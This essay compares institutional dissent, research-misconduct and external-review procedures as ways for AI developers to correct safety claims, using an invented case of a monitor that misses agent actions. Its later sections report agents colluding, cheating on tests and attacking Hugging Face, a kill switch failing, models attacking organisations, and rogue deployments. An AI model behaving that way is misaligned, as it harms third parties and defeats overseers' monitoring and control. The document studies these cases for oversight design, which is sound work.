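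Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, report on a workshop and interviews in which former officials both valued and criticised the agency's Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process. One former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it. Participants also said that cases sometimes took years and that the agency had historically given trivial and serious issues equal weight. Some filers only wanted the agency to record their view, not to overturn a decision. Most participants had been commissioners or managers, so the complaints about delay come mainly from people who had to answer the filings.

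The NRC's March 2026 revision addresses those complaints. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency now aims to finish a DPO in 11 to 21 business days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15, down from 59. Staff who handle a case will work on nothing else until they finish. A new screening tool ranks issues by safety significance, and the more significant ones get more resources. The two procedures together handle at most about ten cases a year, so the agency can probably spare the staff.

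The agency's two tests of the new non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 business days. They give little evidence about DPOs, whose panels previously had 75 business days for the report alone. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. That may be true of simple cases, but a review that needs 75 days will be less thorough if it has to be done in 21.

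The screening tool raises a harder problem, because safety significance is often what people disagree about. If the head of safety's estimate of one damaging action in a million determined the engineer's place in the queue, the engineer would start the review at a disadvantage. A second person should at least check a low ranking. Lutz and Cole point to a useful model in the NRC's inspection programme, where inspectors can drop an issue of very low significance only if they record why, and can reopen it if new information appears.

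### NASA's formal dissent

NASA's procedure sends a disagreement up the management chain, without a panel. Under its project management rules, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a formal dissent. When time permits, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The dissenter can appeal upwards as far as the NASA Administrator. In an urgent case, the two sides can present their positions orally and complete the paperwork afterwards. NASA's procedure would suit the dispute over halting the agents better than the old DPO, because the repair would be finished before an NRC panel had begun its work. But it offers less independence, since every judge is a manager in the same organisation and the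 dissenter has no say in choosing them.

### Robinson's case for nuclear practice in AI

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI developers should learn from nuclear power. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 advanced model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

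Robinson argued that OpenAI grew by trial and error, and that this method becomes unacceptable as the potential harm from errors grows. He wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face hack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He thought AI labs had far less redundancy than nuclear plants, even though an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any single meltdown.

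OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These additional safeguards address part of the complaint, but not Robinson's objection to the pace of launches. Robinson acknowledged that he was still working out how to put the change into practice (C5N, *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*).

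A procedure like the DPO could be part of that change, but one reasonable objection to copying it is that AI has few settled standards. Nuclear engineers can argue about whether a plant meets its licence or whether someone has applied an accepted method correctly, whereas a dissenter in AI may have no firm standard on which to base a disagreement. Robinson's own essay supports the objection, because he complained that the industry had failed even to define alignment, the problem of making AI respect human values.

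The objection is right that an AI panel would have a harder job, because there is no agreed threshold for deciding whether an 11% chance of serious damage justifies halting the agents for two weeks. But nuclear standards are less settled than the objection implies. Participants told Lutz and Cole that NRC offices interpret "risk-informed" regulation inconsistently, but the agency still runs its dissent procedures.

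The DPO also worked without a settled standard. It required an established position, which the NRC directive defined as one in a signed and dated official document. An AI developer can meet that condition now. If the head of safety wrote down the decision to keep the agents running, with the estimate of one damaging action in a million and the reasons for it, the engineer could challenge the estimate and a panel could review it.

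## Investigating an alleged breach: the research misconduct procedure

A panel reviewing a technical disagreement can reject an estimate without accusing anyone. But if the invented engineer reports that a colleague knew about the missing 12% and published the 99% figure anyway, the reviewer has to decide whether that colleague did something wrong, and that decision could end a career. Universities face the same problem when somebody alleges that a scientist faked a result. In the United States, universities that receive federal health funding follow 42 CFR Part 93, a regulation that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote in 2024. The new version, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), has applied in full since 1 January 2026.

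Under this rule, the institution investigates its own researchers, and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), a part of HHS, reviews the result. The rule covers biomedical and behavioural research supported by the Public Health Service (PHS), a group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. Industrial laboratories count as institutions, so an AI company that took PHS money would have to follow the rule, but only for the research that money supported.

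### What counts as misconduct

Research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the record does not accurately represent the research. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit.

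*Subpart A—General* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires an institution to prove more than the act itself. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the allegation is more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal court.

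Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026) explains that the researcher must have known about the risk, so it is not enough to show that they should have taken more care. Investigators can look for evidence of that knowledge in e-mails, file metadata and earlier drafts.

The definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion. Under the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), an institution need not rule out honest error when there is no evidence of it, but it must consider any such evidence, whoever provides it. ORI recommends checking whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether most of the errors fit the researcher's hypothesis. If the institution concludes that the error was honest, it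 may close the case.

### From allegation to appeal

The procedure has six stages. The first four belong to the institution, and the eCFR's *Subpart C—Responsibilities of Institutions* sets them out.

| Stage | Question | Deadline | Who handles it | What they record | What the accused can see or do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Does the allegation fit the definition, concern covered research and give enough detail to look for evidence? | "Promptly" | The research integrity officer or another designated official | The assessment, with reasons if it ends there | No notice required yet |
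| Inquiry | Is there enough substance to investigate? | 90 days, or longer with recorded reasons | An official or a committee of experts | An inquiry report, including any sign of honest error | Receives notice and the report, and can comment |
| Investigation | Did misconduct occur, who committed it and in what state of mind? | 180 days, unless ORI extends it | Normally a committee, with relevant scientific expertise | Interview transcripts, a list of the evidence and a conclusion on each allegation | Receives transcripts, the draft report and access to the evidence, with 30 days to comment |
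| Institution's decision | Does the institution find misconduct, and what will it do? | Within the same 180 days | A deciding official, who cannot also be the research integrity officer | A written decision | Can appeal if the institution allows it |
| Federal oversight | Was the process fair and thorough, and should ORI make its own finding? | None | ORI | An administrative record, and a charge letter if ORI makes a finding | Can see the whole record, submit information and meet ORI |
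| Federal appeal | Are ORI's findings reasonable and free of material errors of law or fact? | 30 days to file, and a ruling within 60 days of the last submission | An administrative law judge, whose ruling the Assistant Secretary for Health may change | A written ruling | Can argue from the existing record, with no right to add to it |

Once an official decides that an allegation warrants an inquiry, the institution must promptly collect the research records, list them and store them securely. Whenever possible, it must do this before or when it tells the accused. If the accused deliberately destroys records after learning of the allegation, the destruction is itself evidence of misconduct.

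The inquiry decides only whether to investigate. It cannot end in a finding of misconduct, which protects researchers from being judged on a quick look at part of the evidence. In the investigation, which is much more thorough, the institution must interview the accused, the person who made the allegation and any other available person with relevant information. It must also follow up signs of further misconduct. If the committee recommends no finding on an allegation, it must still explain why in detail in its report.

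The person who made the allegation has far fewer rights than the accused. The institution may share the inquiry's result and parts of the reports with the complainant, but it doesn't have to. Only the accused can use the federal appeal. If an AI company copied these rules for its own staff, the engineer would be told less than under OpenAI's misconduct track.

The eCFR's *Subpart D—Responsibilities of the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* allows ORI to send a deficient record back to the institution, gather more evidence and make its own finding. HHS can then require a correction or retraction, put the researcher's funded work under supervision or try to recover the money. The eCFR's *Subpart E—Opportunity To Contest ORI Findings of Research Misconduct* suspends the contested findings and penalties while the researcher appeals within HHS. The judge cannot order either side to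 hand over further documents, so the quality of the institution's original record still matters on appeal.

### How many cases end in a finding

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) makes very few findings of its own. The figures below come from its *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
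| Cases closed | 119 | 177 |
| Closed before a full investigation | 39 | 50 |
| Institution investigated and found no misconduct, and ORI agreed | 31 | 43 |
| Institution found misconduct, but ORI made no finding of its own | 43 | 82 |
| ORI found misconduct | 6 | 2 |

The 2025 column doesn't show that only two of 446 allegations were true, because many of the cases ORI closed that year began earlier, and ORI generally opens a case only when it receives a completed investigation report. ORI's decision to make no finding in 82 cases left the institution's own finding in place and was not an acquittal. ORI may have thought the institution's penalties were enough.

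Assuming institutions also found misconduct wherever ORI did, they found it in 49 of the 80 cases that ORI closed after an investigation in 2024, and in 84 of 127 in 2025. Institutions are evidently willing to find against their own researchers after a full investigation. But these figures don't include sound allegations that institutions dismissed at the assessment stage. Institutions must record their reasons for dismissing an allegation so that ORI can review them, but ORI may never do so.

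ORI added its own finding in 12% of those misconduct cases in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Retraction Watch's *ORI has released just two misconduct findings this year* (2025) reported that two was the lowest number since at least 2006, compared with an average of about ten a year. It also described staff cuts across the federal government early in 2025 and years of turnover among ORI's directors. ORI closed more cases in 2025 than in 2024, so it wasn't simply doing less. A short-staffed office may prefer to accept an institution's penalties because making its own finding takes more work and the researcher can appeal it.

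### Delay and the institution's own interests

An institution may take up to 90 days for the inquiry, 30 to begin the investigation and 180 to complete it, for a total of 300 days without extensions. The Office of Research Integrity then starts its own review, which has no deadline.

The case of Ariel Fernández, a chemist at Rice University in Texas, shows how long the federal part can take. A graduate student reported possible image manipulation in 2009, and ORI received the university's report on 30 June 2010. According to Retraction Watch (2026), the report found "repeated, deliberate acts of research misconduct". ORI did not send Fernández a charge letter until 9 November 2022, more than 12 years later. An administrative law judge upheld the case in May 2025, and ORI's notice of its finding is dated 1 May 2026, about 17 years after the student's complaint. Fernández denies the allegations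 and has called the findings government retaliation. The case is extreme and is little guide to the usual delay, but nothing in the current rule would prevent another like it.

Rice's handling of the case also shows how an institution's interests can conflict with its findings. The Scientist's *Scientist Accused of Faking NIH Email in Misconduct Case* reports that the university reached a settlement in 2010 under which it paid Fernández $240,000 and waived all claims against him, and he left. Rice may have judged this cheaper than a fight over dismissal. The misconduct finding survived because a federal office already had the report. Under the current rule, an institution that plans to close a case because of a settlement must tell ORI first, and ORI can order it to finish the process.

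The rule addresses individual conflicts of interest more directly than institutional ones. Nobody who handles a case may have an unresolved personal, professional or financial conflict with the accused, the accuser or a witness. But a committee of professors with no such ties still works for a university that could lose grants and reputation if it finds misconduct. Small institutions with a conflict of their own may ask the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) for guidance, but the rule has no matching provision for large ones. ORI can step into any case but doesn't have to. In September 2026, it released separate guidance on conflicts of interest, which it describes as covering officials and members of institutions.

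### Investigating oneself or handing the case to a national board

The UK relies even more on the employer. Universities there investigate their own researchers, and no national body reviews each case as ORI does. Outsiders depend largely on the annual statements that universities publish about research integrity. UK CORI, the national committee on research integrity, found only 75% of these statements for 2023/24, down from 78% the year before. Most of the higher education institutions reported on allegations and investigations, but nobody can tell from a published count whether a particular decision was right.

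In 2020, Sweden moved decisions about research misconduct from employers to a national board, made up of researchers and chaired by a judge. Universities must refer suspected fabrication, falsification or plagiarism to the board, which decides whether misconduct occurred. The university then decides what to do about it. This largely prevents the employer's interests from influencing the finding, though the university still has to recognise a suspected case and refer it. Universities also still handle lesser departures from good research practice.

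AI developers' procedures are closest to the UK model, but the developers publish less. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's provides for sending the file to an outside body that can reopen the case. A Swedish-style board for AI would be more independent, but it would need the power to demand a company's logs. It would also need a broader remit, because many false safety claims would fall outside the definition of research misconduct.

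### What an AI developer could copy

The rules on evidence would transfer almost unchanged. Before anyone told the monitor team about the engineer's report, a person outside that team would copy the logs, the monitor's settings and the drafts of the public statement. Copying early is particularly important for software, because a system may delete old logs automatically, and rerouting the missing actions could erase evidence of how they went missing. Copying need not delay the repair, since the US rule accepts copies that have substantially the same value as evidence. A company that asks staff not to run their own investigations, as OpenAI does, has to make the copies itself.

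A separate inquiry would also work well, though 90 days is far too long for it. Somebody with access to the logs could probably find out within a day or two whether any actions bypass the monitor. If none do, the company can close the matter with a short record, without harming anyone's reputation. If some do, it can start the repair at once and take longer to investigate who knew what.

Requiring written findings on each allegation would stop a company from answering only the easiest part of a report. For example, the engineer could see that the reviewer had confirmed the 12% gap but found no evidence that anyone knew about it. The ban on one person acting as both research integrity officer and deciding official is also worth copying, given the double role of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

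### Why the definition of misconduct does not fit

The definition transfers badly, because whether it covers a false statement depends on what somebody knew. The engineer's discovery is compatible with at least four accounts of how the 99% came about:

- The monitor team counted the actions it could see and had no reason to suspect that there were others. This is honest error.
- A careful team would have checked for other actions, but this one did not think of it. This is careless, but not reckless.
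- A colleague had warned the team that some agents might run outside the monitor, and the team published the figure without looking. This is probably reckless.
- The team knew about the missing 12% and left it out. This is knowing falsification, since falsification includes omitting data.

In all four cases the public figure is equally wrong and the same number of actions go unmonitored. Only the last two could be misconduct, and an investigator would still have to show a significant departure from accepted practice. That would be hard in AI, where developers have few agreed rules for calculating or reporting a safety figure. A company can also mislead by publishing only the most flattering of several accurate results, and without such rules it is unclear when leaving out the others amounts to falsification.

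Nobody has counted how many safety overclaims fall into each group, but carelessness and selective reporting are probably much more common than invention. Anthropic's oversight about its human feedback platforms, for example, seems to be a case of carelessness or selective reporting. A misconduct procedure would probably have cleared everyone involved, but the company's risk rating needed correcting anyway.

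The US rule also focuses on individual guilt, and an investigation report that recommends a finding of misconduct must name the people responsible. In a large company, one team may know that some agents run outside the monitor while another writes the public statement. Both teams could act honestly and the company would still have published something false. A developer therefore needs to decide whether the statement is true before asking whether anyone is to blame, and to correct a false statement even if no one is.

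Proof on the balance of probabilities is a reasonable standard for blaming a person, but too demanding for taking precautions. Suppose the engineer's evidence makes it only 40% likely that the gap exists. A misconduct committee would have to call the allegation unproven. But the company should still expect an average of 48,000 of the next million actions to go unwatched, which is ample reason to check the monitor and perhaps restrict the agents. The US rule similarly requires an institution to notify ORI immediately, at any stage, if it has reason to believe that public health or safety is at risk or that research should stop.

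A private developer would find the funder's role the hardest part of this procedure to reproduce. PHS agencies may release research money only to institutions that have given ORI an assurance, renewed each year, that they follow the rule. ORI can revoke the assurance for substantial or repeated failures, so a university that suppresses a case risks its federal health funding. This pressure may soon increase. Mondaq's *Research Integrity Could Become The New Funding Edge* describes a rule, proposed in May 2026, under which federal agencies would weigh an institution's commitment to research integrity when they award grants. An AI company that gets its money from investors and customers has no comparable funder. It could adopt every stage of the US procedure and still lose nothing by ignoring the result, unless a regulator, a contract or its own board held it accountable for that decision.

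## Asking an outside reviewer to test a safety claim

Some AI developers have let outsiders examine a safety claim and publish their opinion of it, although no funder requires them to. While external reviewers cannot order a developer to fix a problem, they can tell the public that the evidence doesn't support the claim, which puts some pressure on the developer to respond.

### What the two sides have to settle first

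If the developer in the invented example asks a reviewer to test its monitoring, the two must first agree on which claim to test. Preferably, they should choose one that the reviewer can confirm or refute from records, such as the 99% figure, rather than "our monitoring is adequate".

The reviewer also needs access to the right records, which can affect the result more than the reviewer's skill. If the developer hands over the monitor's own log, the reviewer will get 99%, just as the monitor team did. If the reviewer can draw 100 random actions from a complete record kept by another system, about 13 of them will be unreviewed, whereas the public figure implies one.

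The complete record will contain trade secrets and security details, so the developer will want a confidentiality agreement and a chance to read the review before it is published. It may also want the right to remove information from the published version. Removing a server's name does no harm, but without the 12%, readers couldn't check the verdict. One compromise lets the reviewer disclose that the developer removed something, and whether the conclusion depends on it, without revealing what it was.

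The agreement should also cover payment and publication. A reviewer who depends on fees from the developer has a reason to please it. A developer that can block publication, or end the review early without anyone knowing, can keep a bad result from the public.

### The rules in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires Anthropic to complete a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The public version is "significantly redacted" if the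 redactions prevent a reader from meaningfully judging whether to agree with the report.

A heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold therefore needs no outside review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of Anthropic's board, requests one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. Anthropic seems to have sought its reviews so far voluntarily.

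When the rules do apply, they are fairly strong. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic may remove only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses whether the report gives enough information and reasons well, states any disagreements, and recommends ways to reduce risk. It also assesses the redactions, including whether they are fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency and whether they are relevant to its disagreements. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

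Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and a reason to be candid. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family tie, romantic relationship or shared home with anyone who works there. The rules don't forbid payment, but they advise against choosing a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted risk report, and the company expects them to speak up if the public version hides too much. If the invented engineer were among them, they could compare the monitoring figure in the full report with their own count. A separate third-party review, held about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed the RSP's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

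### METR's first review of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argues that Anthropic's models of summer 2025 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It defines sabotage as harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report as practice for future obligations, together with an internal review and a review by METR.

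METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes its procedure in unusual detail. From 20 August, a small METR team had access to the unredacted draft report, the planned redactions, the draft internal review and samples of test data, and could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which its verdict would depend, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one.

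METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By publication it had interviewed one volunteer and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is weak evidence about a whole company, but the method is good because employees can't simply repeat official answers they haven't read.

The checklist also led to a correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less accurate record of what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone lied.

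METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage. Every external reviewer should ask this question, because it takes one line and may bring a concern like the engineer's to someone outside the management chain.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident that it could detect bad motives in the model and that the model's awareness of being tested had little effect on the results. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. Anthropic dealt with many of these, so the final version lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, including a few new ones. METR found the redactions reasonable, though it could not directly verify the company's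 estimates of how much computing power training had used.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March. It published separate reviews of the text dated 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March, so readers could see what had changed. METR also saw five passages that were missing from the public version of the report.

### A sound conclusion with inadequate support

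The review of the February 2026 risk report was less favourable. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section in May, using non-public material supplied for this review and an earlier one, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

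Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", an error that matters more in a small sample. METR also objected that the argument left out the possible danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

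METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. METR agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Anthropic's claim was therefore probably true but still an overclaim. A reviewer who reports only "we agree" or "we disagree" would miss this. This matters because a company that reaches the right answer by a weak method may use the same method on its next model and get the wrong answer.

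METR expected Anthropic to update the public report and wrote a second review to cover the anticipated changes. In that review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported, so the planned changes evidently did not meet its main objection.

The same February report had overlooked the missing filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. METR's review covered only automated research, so the filters were outside its scope. A reviewer who starts from the developer's written argument will also find it easier to criticise what is there than to notice what the developer left out.

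### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discussed at length "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the danger that AI systems with wide access would pursue harmful aims of their own. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

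Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

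These reasons make the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. If a model is safe because of what it cannot do, that safety will lapse as models improve. Good monitoring might keep models safe for longer. A reader who saw only "METR agrees that the risk was low" would learn almost nothing about the risk from the next model.

Under the RSP's redaction rules, a reviewer is asked whether any redaction is material to a disagreement. The withheld examples made the monitoring look worse, so anyone who relied on the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, but it could have given the public a less flattering summary of them. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept their conclusions.

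METR had far more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It used extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Disputes over thresholds matter because the RSP requires outside review only once Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research.

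### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, reviewers could examine an actual incident, rather than a risk report's argument about what might happen. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, would assess how its models had behaved. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist did the assessment.

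*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the review. OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned and how far they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans for repair.

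The investigators planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, because the company twice invited them back to look at more data. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board. The second search was better because the first would tend to miss agents that had taken part without leaving those signs.

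They also tested how complete the data was by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The invented developer could have used much the same check on its monitor, and would have found the missing 12% in an afternoon.

About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents in the test had tasks that they could not complete as instructed, and they had looked for ways to cheat. The investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

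The investigators' account has serious limits, which they acknowledge. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it and spot-checked the results. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors, expected that others remained, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

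OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say their text notes any other redaction that mattered to their conclusions. The model's training would help explain why its agents behaved as they did, but the agreement had already excluded that question, so the public account covers the events well and their causes much less well.

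The Decoder reports that METR asked for broader access in such investigations, so that it could run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed nine researchers and had access to most of the transcripts.

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues said plainly that the outside investigators had not seen that document and did not vouch for it. This helps because two reports released together can easily look like one endorsed account.

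### Reviewers with a desk at the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reported that the company had also signed an agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work under the new terms. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the material and report their reasoned conclusions.

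Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

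METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, is in the lowest tier. A favourable review from that tier deserves less weight because the public might not have seen an unfavourable one.

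Continuing access should help most with finding omissions. A reviewer who works alongside staff might hear that some agents run outside the monitor, while a visitor working from a risk report would have to guess what it leaves out. Staff must be willing to talk, though, and OpenAI's autumn dismissals, which involved contact with outside researchers, may have made staff at any developer more cautious. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

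### Independence and access

Deeper access has not so far meant that the public sees more. The terms of five METR engagements, one of them shared with Redwood, show the problem:

| Engagement | The developer's control over publication | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Review of the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Four developers, early 2026 | Redaction of their own information, with no right to approve the report | Some supporting detail |
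| OpenAI, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Some context about the main model |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last row refers to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on points where another expert might have judged differently.

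By contrast, Anthropic had a full veto over the October 2026 review and removed nothing. Those reviewers had seen only a report, whereas the November team had seen data that competitors would want. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a developer's openness unless readers also know how much the reviewer saw.

The second row of the table covers METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. Any of the four companies could have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its information. METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced the pilot's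 design and some of its own decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's staff are too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants work under stricter independence rules. The RSP's ban on close personal relationships is narrower than Gyges would like, since it covers relatives, partners and housemates but not friends.

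Gyges is right about METR's limited authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot end its supervisor's mandate, and Anthropic can end METR's. The record gives less support to the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it, because a captured reviewer would probably have been less critical than METR was. METR called one risk report's support inadequate and another's far from adequate, and it publicly questioned whether Anthropic had missed its own early warning.

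Reviewers' dependence on the developer shows more clearly in what they don't get to examine. OpenAI excluded safeguards and repairs, which did not bias the investigators' answers but kept them from the questions that matter most for a correction pathway. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Money may matter less than access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits and could not have analysed the data in time without them.

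Better contracts would not solve every problem with outside review. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor offers an expert opinion that outsiders cannot check. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a much weaker one to checking a figure such as the 99%, for which a reviewer needs only a clear definition and a complete log.

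California's September 2026 laws cover auditors and independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check developers' safety work. A statute can set terms that a developer would otherwise negotiate for itself, such as who may act as a reviewer, what ties to the company disqualify them and which records the company must hand over. The records would matter most in the invented engineer's case, because even a fully independent auditor would still certify the 99% figure if it saw only the monitor's own log.

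## Correcting a published claim

An auditor with a complete log can show that the 99% figure is false, but people who read the original statement will keep believing it until a correction appears where they can see it. Scholarly journals have the most detailed rules for corrections. Many follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers. In September 2025, COPE issued the current version of its retraction guidance and separate guidance on expressions of concern.

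### The grades of correction

| Grade | When it applies | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error leaves the conclusions standing and involves no misconduct | It stays, with a notice attached |
| Expression of concern | The concerns are substantial and credible, but the editor does not yet know enough to decide | It stays, with a warning attached |
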